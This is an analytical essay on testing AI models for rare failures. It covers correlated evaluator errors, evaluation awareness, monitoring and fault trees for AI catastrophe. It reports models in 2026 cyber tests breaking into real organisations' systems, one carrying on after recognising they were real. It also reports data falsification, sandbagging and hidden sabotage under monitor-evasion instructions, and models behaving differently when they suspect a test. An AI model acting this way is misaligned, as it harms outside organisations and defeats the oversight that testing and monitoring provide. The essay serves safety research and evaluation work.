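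The argument also applies only to the techniques Dung and Mai chose. They left out monitoring, safety testing and outside controls, which they consider promising additional layers. Some of the techniques may be incompatible, in which case a developer could not use them together. But their main recommendation, to find out whether safeguards fail together before counting them as separate, is sound. Goel and colleagues, for example, cite earlier research which found that removing dangerous knowledge from a model works in much the same way as training it to refuse harmful requests, although researchers had proposed the first method as a complement to the second.

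### What a correlated reviewer still catches

A reviewer that misses 30% of wrong answers still catches the other 70%, so it may be well worth using. In the opening example, the reviewer approves 930 of 1,000 answers, of which 15 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 5% before review to 1.6% among approved answers. The review becomes dangerous only if people act as if that rate were close to zero.

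Kohli's results support this reply. On the 319 items where all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while the best single judge was wrong on 28% of all items. Part of the difference arises because the judges agree more often on easy items, but separating easy items from doubtful ones is itself useful. A person would still have to decide the other 681 items. If the judges' errors had been independent, the error rate on the unanimous items would have been about 0.02%, so agreement provides some evidence, but far less than it would if the errors were independent.

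Majority voting has a weaker record, because poor models can outvote a good one. A vote among Kohli's nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. In the Colombian test, a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, and the best single model scored 90.5%. But finding the best model requires an answer key, and a user who can't tell which models are good may still gain from voting. Ron and colleagues found that a vote among three AI-written programs failed about a third as often as a single program.

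*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared ways of adding diversity by testing code from 12 models on 224 problems. Using different models reduced shared failures most, using different programming languages helped moderately, and changing the prompt made almost no difference. Even so, voting helped less than half as much as it would have if failures were independent. Kohli also found that rewording the prompt barely changed the correlation between judges, and that asking them to reason step by step increased it.

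In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and measured the share of wrong answers that a reviewer accepted, which is the 30% in the opening example. Reviewers improved results most when they checked models from other families, and least when they checked their own answers. The more a reviewer's own solutions resembled the first model's, the more often it accepted wrong ones. Goel and colleagues found that a strong model trained on a weaker model's answers also improved more when the two made different mistakes.

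Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. In Kohli's test, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. On one set of problems, Chen found an average correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.46 between them. On a harder set, the averages were 0.40 within families and 0.38 between them. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), where 15 small models estimate unknown quantities, models of the same family are not distinguishably more correlated than others. Developers therefore have to measure how much the models' errors overlap on their own task, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends repeating the measurement whenever a model changes.

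The task also affects how much a review can achieve. Lu and colleagues found larger gains in mathematics and logic than in factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. A completed Sudoku is far easier to check than to solve, and an ordinary program can check it without any of the language model's training. But *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that software reviewers, however different, usually work from the same specification, so they could all miss an omission like the one in Ariane 5's.

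## Rare model behaviours that tests before release do not reveal

A language model can answer almost every request acceptably and still give a harmful answer to one unusual kind of request. If nobody makes a request of that kind during testing, the developer releases the model without knowing about the problem. This is a dormant defect, like the conversion error in Ariane 5's software.

Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that software faults exist from the start of a system's life. A model's defect is likewise present at release, unlike the failure of a standby battery, which can arise with age, and only the number of requests grows afterwards. If a fraction p of requests produce a harmful answer and users send N requests a day, the model gives about pN harmful answers a day from its release until the developer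 corrects the defect.

Every copy of the model has the same defect, so the defect is also a common cause of failure. Asking a second copy the same question still gives some protection, because a language model's output is partly random and the model may refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next. Suppose one request in 100,000 is dangerous, and the model answers such requests harmfully 30% of the time. A single copy then gives a harmful answer with probability 3 × 10⁻⁶. Two copies given the same request both answer harmfully with probability 10⁻⁵ × 0.3², or 9 × 10⁻⁷, which is 100,000 times the probability if their failures were independent.

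### What 100,000 clean queries allow

Suppose a developer tries 100,000 test queries and gets no harmful response. By the rule of three, the probability of a harmful response could still be as high as 3 × 10⁻⁵ per query. If users send 100 million queries a day, they could get up to 3,000 harmful responses a day.

A model with a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ would pass this test 90% of the time and then give about 100 harmful responses a day. Showing that the rate is below one a day would take 300 million queries without a harmful response, which is three days of traffic. If the judge checking the responses misses 30% of the harmful ones, the 100,000 tests provide only as much evidence as 70,000 with a perfect judge, and the upper limit on the failure probability rises to 4.3 × 10⁻⁵.

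OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, describes a test of about this size. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding tool, and had Astra redo the last step of each while another model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor graded the results from 0 to 4 for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that the user had not authorised or would object to. It graded 34 results at level 3, which covers actions such as deleting cloud data without asking, and none at level 4, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

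With no level 4 flags in 54,218 tasks, the upper limit on their rate is 55 per million tasks, assuming the monitor would have recognised every case. The test is more informative as a comparison between models. Astra received 53% fewer level 3 flags than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which received 73 on the same tasks. The 95% confidence interval for that reduction is roughly 30% to 69%, if the two counts are treated as independent. OpenAI warns that its staff's tasks differ from those of outside customers. In another test, Astra never attacked a decoy target, but OpenAI says a rate of zero doesn't establish that the model would respect every limit in real use.

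### Why longer testing gives diminishing returns

Engineers met this problem in flight-control software long before language models existed. Butler and Finelli consider a system that must fail with a probability of no more than 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure has to be about

10 / 10⁻⁹ = 10¹⁰ hours.

If engineers test one copy until it fails, they should expect to wait 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies side by side reduces the wait to 114 years, but engineers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such systems. A single failure would also give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

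AI developers can test for rare failures more easily, because they can run many copies of a model at once. Showing that a harmful response occurs less than once in a billion queries takes three billion queries without one, or 30 days of traffic in the example above. That would be expensive but possible. Butler and Finelli found that testing is also feasible for a system that receives one input a month, if engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second. The expected test time is then 16 days.

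Developers correct the failures they find and test again. In one program that Butler and Finelli examine, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first correction to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the flight-control requirement after 23 corrections, but finding the 23rd error alone would take about 340,000 years. Testers find the frequent errors first, so the errors that remain rarely cause failures.

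*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports the same pattern in a command and control system. After the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the mean time to failure that the program had reached, and after the 130th it was 70 times. The paper also cites data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Across a million copies running continuously, such a fault would cause about 200 errors a year.

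A correction can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except a long run without failures afterwards. This is a particular problem for language models because retraining changes the numerical parameters that the model uses for all its answers. Tests that the old version passed are therefore weaker evidence about the new one.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculate how confident a clean record should make someone who starts with no other evidence. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is

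t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The chance of another failure-free period of the same length is therefore 50%, so a system needs a billion hours of failure-free testing to have a 50% chance of surviving another billion. The same formula applies to queries: after 100,000 without a failure, the chance that the next 100 million will all be failure-free is 0.1%.

The result depends on assuming at the start that all failure rates are equally plausible. A developer with good reason to expect a low rate may claim higher reliability, but then most of the confidence comes from that reason and little from the test. Littlewood and Strigini show that an engineer who claims, after a 1,000-hour test, that a system has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure essentially has to have believed this before the test.

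A developer's record with earlier models is limited evidence that a new model is safe. After n successes in n attempts, and with no other evidence, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability of success on the next attempt at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Five safe models in a row would therefore leave a one in seven chance that the sixth is unsafe. This estimate also assumes that the new model resembles the old ones, but developers release new models largely because the new models can do more.

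### Forecasting failures from near misses

An ordinary test records only whether each response was harmful. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, get more from each query by measuring how close it came to producing a harmful response. Their method has five steps:

1. Collect a sample of queries like those expected in use.
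2. Measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's response to it shows the harmful behaviour. Researchers can sample many responses to the same query, or calculate the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful response.
3. Keep the ten queries with the highest probabilities.
4. Convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot it against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high. For a large class of distributions, the statistical theory of extreme values predicts that these points lie close to a straight line.
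5. Extend the line to the fraction 1/n to forecast the highest elicitation probability among n queries.

On such a line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. If the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third. The forecast is then that each further tenfold increase will shrink the exponent by a third of its current value.

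| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |

A test that sampled one response to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have been clean, yet the forecast shows a serious risk at a hundred times that scale. Jones and colleagues also forecast the probability of at least one harmful response among all n queries,

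1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ),

which can be high even if no single query is very risky.

The forecasts were tested on queries about 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 queries asking how to make it. Each forecast was based on a sample of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared with the highest elicitation probability in a separate set of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to forecast 90,000.

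The new method's average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries, not just the riskiest ten, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method, and underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates. In a smaller test that sampled whole responses and checked them for useful instructions, the average error was a factor of 1.5.

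A developer can use these results as a warning that a clean test is misleading, but not to certify a low failure rate. The line is fitted to only ten points, so it is sensitive to chance. If the riskiest of the 1,000 queries in the table had measured 10⁻⁴·⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have fallen from 1.7% to 0.3%.

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many queries as in the original sample. From a sample of 100,000 queries, a forecast over that range would reach 100 million, which is one day of traffic in the example above. They expect the method to work at larger scales but haven't shown that it does. They also drew the small and large samples from the same source, whereas real attackers change their queries when the first ones fail.

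The method also works only if the test sample includes near misses of varying degree. Suppose a model behaves badly only when a request contains one particular phrase, and never comes close otherwise. A sample without the phrase would contain no near misses, so the line fitted to it could not be used to predict the failure. Someone also has to specify the harmful behaviour before measuring it, so the forecast can't cover kinds of harm nobody has thought of.

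### Models that recognise a test

Every calculation so far assumes that the tests resemble real use. For ordinary software, this means choosing inputs in the same proportions as users would. Unlike a battery, a language model may also notice that it is being tested (researchers call this evaluation awareness) and behave differently.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked whether each came from a test. The score was the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest.

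Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they treat these scores as an upper limit on how well the models recognise tests unprompted. But a model might conceal what it knows, and nobody has tested whether the answers are honest. The real transcripts came from public sources, which may not match any company's traffic. The scores also depend on which model wrote those transcripts.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes the model's behaviour. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises a random half of 100,000 clean tests, only 50,000 count, and the upper limit on its failure probability only doubles, to 6 × 10⁻⁵. If it recognises 99%, only 1,000 count, and the limit rises to 0.3%, or 300,000 harmful responses a day. If it recognises every test that could have exposed the defect, the clean results give no upper limit.

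Developers therefore need to know which tests a model recognised. They usually look for signs in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, but this may miss many cases. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined the internal activity of six models with public parameters. In every model they found a signal that separated test questions from real conversations, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign that it suspected a test, and the strength of the signal barely predicted which responses contained one.

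The test questions and real conversations also differed in subject and style, so the signal may partly reflect those differences. But strengthening the signal made some of the models mention testing more often, which suggests it is related to evaluation.

### What developers conclude in their 2026 system cards

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra for deception and sabotage before its release. In one simulated research task, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. According to the system card, Apollo believes the low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, because of this awareness and the short testing period. Heidari and colleagues cite an earlier case in which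 an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of an Anthropic model for a similar reason.

OpenAI still concludes that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor. In the Codex simulation, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI counted only the tasks in which neither model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol. This check is useful, but it can't exclude tasks that a model recognised as tests without mentioning it. OpenAI also asked Sol to pick the real version of each task from a pair, and Sol chose Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time. Sol would choose a perfect simulation 50% of the time, so this one was fairly realistic.

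Anthropic also reports that its models can recognise when they are being tested, but does not treat this as decisive. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes rates of evaluation awareness as significant and says the model does not always put it into words. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced this awareness significantly more often than earlier models did. Its assessment of Claude Opus 4.8, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.8*, kept the overall alignment risk at "very low" even though the model mentioned testing more often than its recent predecessors. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that Anthropic underestimated evaluation awareness and was more confident in some verdicts than its methods justified, but does not claim that the model is unsafe.

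Anthropic's experiment on Claude Mythos Preview gives a better idea of the size of the bias. Researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to test awareness. According to hugobowne's summary in *Evaluation Awareness*, the model then cooperated more with human misuse, but its deception and power-seeking changed little. Even with suppression, its overall rate of misaligned behaviour stayed below that of two older models tested without it. Test awareness therefore appears to have made some of the results look better, but not to account for all of the improvement over the older models. However, the researchers could suppress only the signals they had found.

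Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%), often after considering that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that the targets are fake, the real risk is lower than 12%, but the institute doesn't yet know whether it does.

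Small differences between tests and use matter even when the model does not recognise that it is being tested. When the institute changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the attacks fell to 2 in 500 runs, about a thirtieth of the earlier rate. An estimate from either set of runs would be badly wrong for customers who write the other kind of instruction.

### Monitoring as a check after release

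Developers also monitor models after release, because real use is the only setting that doesn't have to be simulated. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announces monitoring of all external use in which Astra operates tools. The monitoring covers the model's reasoning as well as its actions.

Monitoring limits the exposure time of a defect, as a periodic check does for a battery. Suppose a monitor detects each harmful response with probability d, independently of the others. On average, 1/d harmful responses occur up to and including the first one it detects. If the developer then takes R days to correct the defect, the expected total is

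1/d + pNR.

With d at 50%, 100 million queries a day and a correction that takes a week, a defect with p = 10⁻⁶ produces about 700 harmful responses, nearly all of them during the week of correction. A defect with p = 10⁻⁹ takes 20 days to detect on average but produces fewer than three harmful responses in total. Speeding up the correction therefore prevents more harm than improving the monitor when a defect is common, but less when it is rare.

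Mechanics can test a battery and find that it is dead before anyone needs it, but a monitor usually detects a model's defect only after a real user has triggered it. Detecting the defect this late is acceptable if the harm is small or reversible. If the first failure could be catastrophic, the monitor has to block the action before it takes effect.

False alarms limit what people can do with the monitor's warnings. At 100 million queries a day, a monitor that wrongly flags one query in 1,000 produces 100,000 false alarms daily. If the behaviour occurs in one query in a million (p = 10⁻⁶) and the monitor detects half of those cases (d = 50%), it correctly flags only about 50 a day.

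The formula also assumes that the monitor has some chance of catching every kind of harmful response. If it always misses one kind, the exposure time for that kind is as long as the model is in use. OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought is often shorter than Sol's and contains less incriminating information. When instructed to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes hid sabotage. These tests measured what Astra can do when told to, and OpenAI did not find it concealing messages within ordinary-looking reasoning.

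A monitor can have dormant failures of its own, so developers have to test it on known bad examples. These tests are especially important for the worst behaviour, which may never occur in normal use. OpenAI reports that its level 4 alarm has gone off only by mistake or in artificial tests of the monitor.

Jones and colleagues suggest also using their forecasts on live traffic. If the highest elicitation probability starts to rise, the developer could act before the first harmful response. Forecasting from real queries would also remove much of the mismatch between tests and use. They have not tried this in a real deployment, and sampling many responses to each query would take a lot of computation.

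A developer can simultaneously correct a defect in every copy of a model that it runs, as Waymo can across its fleet, but not in copies that other people have downloaded and run themselves.

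## Risk models for advanced AI and the failed test isolation of 2026

Nuclear analysts can count how often pumps and diesel generators fail, but analysts estimating the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe have no comparable records because no such catastrophe has happened. Several groups have built risk models anyway. In July 2026, two AI companies disclosed that AI models under test had reached the computer systems of real organisations. These events provide a modest check on whether the risk models cover the right kinds of failure.

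### A fault tree for superintelligent AI

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree whose top event is a global catastrophe caused by an AI far more intelligent than humans. They start from a "seed" AI that can repeatedly improve itself. The catastrophe requires six conditions, all under AND gates:

- Self-improvement can produce a superintelligent AI.
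- People build a seed AI.
- Containment fails, and the AI gains a decisive advantage over humanity.
- People's attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the AI from acting on its unsafe goals.

Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities because they consider many of them too uncertain to estimate without much more research. Anyone who adds numbers later will have to account for dependence between failures. For example, Barrett and Baum cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that nobody could deter an AI with a decisive advantage. If he is right, deterrence always fails once containment has failed. An analyst who gave deterrence an even chance of working, and so multiplied the probability of containment failure by one half, would get half the true risk.

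The diagram also has arrows from possible safety measures to the events they influence. Review boards for risky research appear in two places because they could stop people from building a seed AI and could require containment if someone builds one. A board that overlooks a secret project would fail at both, so missing the project is a possible common cause of the two failures. Barrett and Baum mention that boards might miss secret projects, but the tree has no shared event for this.

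They are more explicit about not knowing how the safety measures combine. For four measures that developers could build into the seed AI, such as safe goals and goals that stay stable as it improves, they label the gate "AND/OR?". The gate is AND if any one measure is enough, since all four must then fail before the AI's goals become unsafe, and OR if the AI needs all four, since a single failure then makes them unsafe. If each measure fails independently with probability 10%, the AND gate gives a 0.01% probability of unsafe goals and the OR gate gives 34%. Refining the 10% would be wasted effort until someone settles which gate is right.

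The containment branch has a similar ambiguity, apparently by accident. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail *or* the superintelligent AI escapes, then restate this as requiring both. If each barrier independently has a 10% chance of failing, containment has a 19% chance of failing under the first reading and 1% under the second. The second reading fits their definition of containment better, because either barrier alone would be enough to keep the AI from gaining its advantage.

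The tree has no separate place for a dormant failure of containment. One branch covers developers who use no containment because they can't, don't think it would work or don't want it. The other covers an AI that escapes, perhaps because people designed or implemented the containment badly. An analyst could put a misconfigured barrier in the second branch, but the tree doesn't distinguish a barrier that fails when the AI attacks it from one that was already open while everybody believed it was closed.

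### Likelihood bands from expert judgement

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) does produce numerical estimates, using a workbook. The workbook takes assessors through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects, its access to the outside world and the parts of society it could harm. For each of these, they write scenarios that lead step by step from the system to a harm. They then rate the severity on a six-level scale and the likelihood on a nine-level scale, which runs from better than one in ten to less than one in a trillion.

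The likelihoods come from test results where there are any, and from expert judgement otherwise. If testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, for instance, an assessor would treat that as partial evidence for one step of a scenario. The steps combine as

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse).

This is the general AND-gate formula, which does not assume independence, so the assessors have to consider how one step affects the next. But the bands are wide. If each of three steps has a probability between 1% and 10%, the product could be anywhere from one in a million to one in a thousand.

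A fault tree adds up the ways a system can fail. The workbook lists every scenario by severity and likelihood, but its summary report card shows the highest risk level in each group of scenarios and overall, not totals. Wisakanto and colleagues chose the maximum so that an average would not dilute the worst finding. But fifty separate scenarios of equal severity, each with a probability of one in 10,000, add up to about one in 200, while the report card would show the level for one in 10,000. Other choices raise the result, such as using the highest estimate when assessors still disagree after comparing their reasons.

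Wisakanto and colleagues include correlation among the mechanisms by which harm can spread, but leave methods for modelling correlated failures across several AI systems to future research. Under their procedure, assessors do not have to consider how long a safeguard could be out of action before anyone noticed, but they must record every key assumption, the evidence for it and how much the result would change if it were wrong. An assessor who assumed that the test environment had no internet access would have had to give evidence for that.

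### Safety cases

Assumptions of this kind are central to safety cases, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers became interested in them. The developer breaks the main claim into smaller ones and provides evidence for each.

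A safety case can use a probability as evidence but doesn't need one. It therefore covers hidden faults and dependence between failures only if someone makes a claim about them, such as "monitoring would work even if isolation had failed", and a reviewer asks for proof.

Wisakanto and colleagues object that developers may define the context so narrowly that the main dangers fall outside it, and that a single false claim can invalidate the whole argument. The second point seems to me more a merit than a defect when the claim is essential. If an argument for safety depends on isolation, readers should be able to see that it fails without isolation. Multiplying many small probabilities can hide that dependence.

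### Newer models that multiply as if steps were independent

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviews the newer quantified models and reports on a workshop with 22 experts. One approach, which Murray and others published in 2025, breaks an attack that uses AI into steps. Analysts start from historical data on attacks without AI. Experts then use an AI model's scores on standard tests to estimate how much the model would raise the probability of success at each step, the number of attackers or the damage. A computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and calculates a range for the yearly damage.

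Most current models treat these quantities as independent, and Jackson and colleagues say that this is rarely justified. A model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Suppose an attack has five steps and the analysts give each a 30% chance of success. Multiplying gives 0.24%. But suppose the 30% is an average over two equally likely possibilities, a capable model that succeeds at each step 55% of the time and a weak one that succeeds 5% of the time. The attack then succeeds with probability

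0.5 × 0.55⁵ + 0.5 × 0.05⁵ ≈ 2.5%,

ten times as high. It is the same error as averaging over easy and hard inputs for separately written programs.

Estimating the dependence properly takes a lot of work, because the number of pairs that could be correlated rises from 10 with five quantities to 45 with ten. Jackson and others proposed a second approach that uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that influence it. Analysts can include defences in the network and show what weakens them together. However, the table of probabilities for an event grows exponentially with the number of influences on it, and experts have to supply most of the entries. A standard network also can't contain feedback loops.

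Some groups have used language models in place of the experts, because few people understand both AI and threats such as cyberattacks. Jackson and colleagues warn that this is circular, since the estimates come from the same kind of system the analysts are assessing. Errors that language models share would then enter the estimates.

Most of these models describe a single moment, with an attacker facing defences in an assumed state. They include no exposure time for a defence that has stopped working. They also cover only some scenarios, so workshop participants suggested reading many of the results as lower bounds.

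### Tests with an open path to the internet

Before releasing a model, AI companies test how well it can break into computers. In a typical exercise, the model has to find a hidden piece of information on another machine in a simulated network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reports that models in such exercises had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

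The exercises took place in environments run by Irregular, a contractor. Anthropic told the models that everything was a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. Some models that could not reach their simulated target found real systems instead and used basic techniques to get in.

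The earliest incidents were in April, and neither company knew about the open connection until late July, so it went unnoticed for at least 12 weeks, and longer if it existed before the first incident. Anthropic found it only because OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had broken out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began checking its records and stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, and identified the three incidents on 24 July. It initially managed to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

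The three incidents involved different exercises and models, but in each one the same misunderstanding had left the environment open. The misunderstanding also weakened another safeguard, the model's own restraint, because a model that has been told it is in a sealed simulation has less reason to stop when it finds a realistic target. One model did stop when it concluded that its target was real, but by then it had already broken in. Another persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, and the third recognised that the systems were real and carried on.

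Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. That is a fair description of the open connection, but less so of the model that carried on. Anthropic itself says that one model's efforts fell short of ideal behaviour, regardless of what the model believed.

According to Anthropic, OpenAI's models got out of their test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software vulnerability, while Anthropic's own models used a path that was already open. The law firm Lowenstein cautions that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern.

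### What the count of 141,006 runs can and can't show

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access and found six that had affected a real organisation, or one in 23,500. This may understate the isolation's failure rate, because most of those runs may have had no open connection. If only 1% of them did, the rate among those would be about one in 235. Four of the six runs also came from one exercise and affected the same organisation, so they do not count as four independent events.

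Before the review, nobody had reported a breach in any of these runs, but nobody had been checking for one. An analyst who treated the lack of reports as zero breaches could have used the rule of three to calculate a meaningless upper limit on the breach rate of 3/141,006, or about one run in 47,000.

Anthropic's account contains no earlier estimate of the probability that a test would reach a real organisation, and Jackson and colleagues describe the danger thresholds in companies' safety frameworks as largely qualitative. So although these events contradicted the assumption that the tests had no internet access, there is no sign that they contradicted a published probability.

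The newer quantified models would probably not have covered the incidents either. So far they have mostly been applied to people who use AI to attack someone, whereas in these incidents the developer was running a safety test.

### Isolation and monitoring as two barriers

A small fault tree shows what an estimate for these tests would have needed. The top event is a model reaching a real organisation's systems without anyone stopping it in time. The two barriers are isolation and monitoring.

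```
A test reaches a real organisation and nobody stops it
└─ AND
   ├─ The model tries a target outside the test
   ├─ Isolation fails
   │  └─ OR
   │     ├─ MISUNDERSTANDING with contractor leaves a path open
   │     └─ The model breaks through a closed path
   └─ Monitoring fails
      └─ OR
         ├─ The monitor misses the run
         └─ MISUNDERSTANDING means nobody watches for outside traffic
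```

The following numbers are invented for illustration, and they leave out the possibility that the model breaks through a closed path. Suppose that a contractor sets up an environment for 100 days of tests and that there is a 2% chance it has an open path from the start. If engineers find the path after one day, it is open for a hundredth of the period, so the average probability that isolation is missing is

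0.02 × 1/100 = 0.02%.

If nobody finds the fault, the probability stays at 2%. The λT/2 formula for batteries doesn't apply, because this fault is present from the first day. Suppose also that a working monitor misses 1% of the runs that get out.

| Assumption | Path open | Monitoring fails, given an open path | Both barriers fail, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers find the path after a day | 0.02% | 1% | 0.0002% |
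| Nobody finds the path for 100 days | 2% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Half of open paths also come with no monitoring | 2% | 50.5% | 1% |
| There is no live monitoring | 2% | 100% | 2% |

The long exposure time raises the result by a factor of 100, and the shared misunderstanding raises it by another factor of 50. That misunderstanding could plausibly affect monitoring, because people who believe an environment is sealed have little reason to look for traffic leaving it. This effect on monitoring is an inference from the tree, and Anthropic doesn't say it happened.

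The last row is probably closest to the real tests. Anthropic ran the models without the misuse filters and monitoring that it normally uses for released models, because it wanted to measure what they could do. It writes that this is safe only if the environment is properly contained, and that real-time monitoring of the logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Isolation was therefore a single point of failure, apart from whatever restraint the models showed.

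The misunderstanding could also affect several developers at once. If three developers each use a different contractor, and each contractor independently has a 2% chance of leaving a path open, the chance that all three developers are exposed is 0.0008%. If they all use one contractor whose mistake affects every customer, that chance is 2%, which is 2,500 times as high. The average number of exposed developers is the same in both cases. One advantage of sharing a contractor is that a developer that finds the fault can alert the contractor, which can then warn the others.

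The branch in which a model breaks through a closed path needs different treatment because a breakout, unlike a misconfiguration, becomes more likely as models become more capable. An estimate based on last year's models would therefore tend to be too low for this year's. Wisakanto and colleagues argue more generally that an AI system can find and exploit ways to fail that nobody has listed, which most machines can't do.

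### Whether such numbers help or mislead

Nobody measured any of the probabilities in that table. Changing the share of open paths that have no monitoring from 50% to 1% lowers the third row from 1% to 0.04%, and there is no evidence for choosing one share over the other. A company could still publish the 0.0002% in the first row and appear careful. Jackson and colleagues report that many workshop participants doubted that detailed AI risk models are worth building with so little data, since they can give a false sense of accuracy. Jackson and colleagues also point out that nobody can validate a model of catastrophes against catastrophes that have not happened.

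Wisakanto and colleagues accept that their estimates will be imprecise and that another team might not reproduce them. But they argue that decisions about dangerous systems have to be made anyway, and that a rough estimate with written reasons is a better basis than an unexamined intuition. Jackson and colleagues add that building a model is useful even before anyone fills in the numbers, because it exposes assumptions and gaps in the evidence.

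The incidents support that claim. To draw the branch for isolation, someone has to ask how isolation could be missing and who would notice, and nobody had settled those questions. But this is more a reason to draw the tree than to calculate with it. A good safety case or a careful checklist might have prompted the same questions.

The estimates do help in comparing remedies. In the third row of the table, a monitor that misses 0.1% of runs instead of 1% lowers the result by less than 1%, while finding the open path on the first day lowers it a hundredfold. If only 1% of open paths are unmonitored, the better monitor almost halves the result, but the early check still lowers it far more. The ranking stays the same even though this change in assumption alters the total by a factor of 25. Jackson and colleagues similarly suggest that agreement about which measure works best may matter more than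 agreement about the absolute risk.

Supporters of the 1975 Reactor Safety Study made the same defence. In both cases, a dependence missing from the tree can reverse the ranking. If the tree left out the shared misunderstanding, the better monitor would appear to reduce the risk tenfold. So a developer could reasonably use such a model to decide what to check first, but the evidence is far too thin to claim that the risk is below some threshold.

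### What the companies changed

Anthropic says it will monitor test transcripts continuously, improve its tools for investigating them and check its contractors more rigorously. It wants to hold test environments to the same security standard as any other system its models run in. It says carefully validating every internet connection before the tests could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. In the fault tree, that validation shortens the exposure time, and closer work with contractors addresses the shared cause.

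More monitoring by the same staff may not add an independent barrier if they rely on the same description of the environment. A direct test would be better evidence of isolation. A program inside the environment would try to reach an outside address, and the exercise would start only if the attempt failed. Anthropic was also discussing a review with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR would have access to all the transcripts.

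Clearer instructions could strengthen the models' own restraint. Anthropic thinks the models probably would not have gone onto the internet if the instructions had explained which systems were part of the exercise. Clearer instructions take little effort to write, but they depend on the model following them, so they can't replace isolation.

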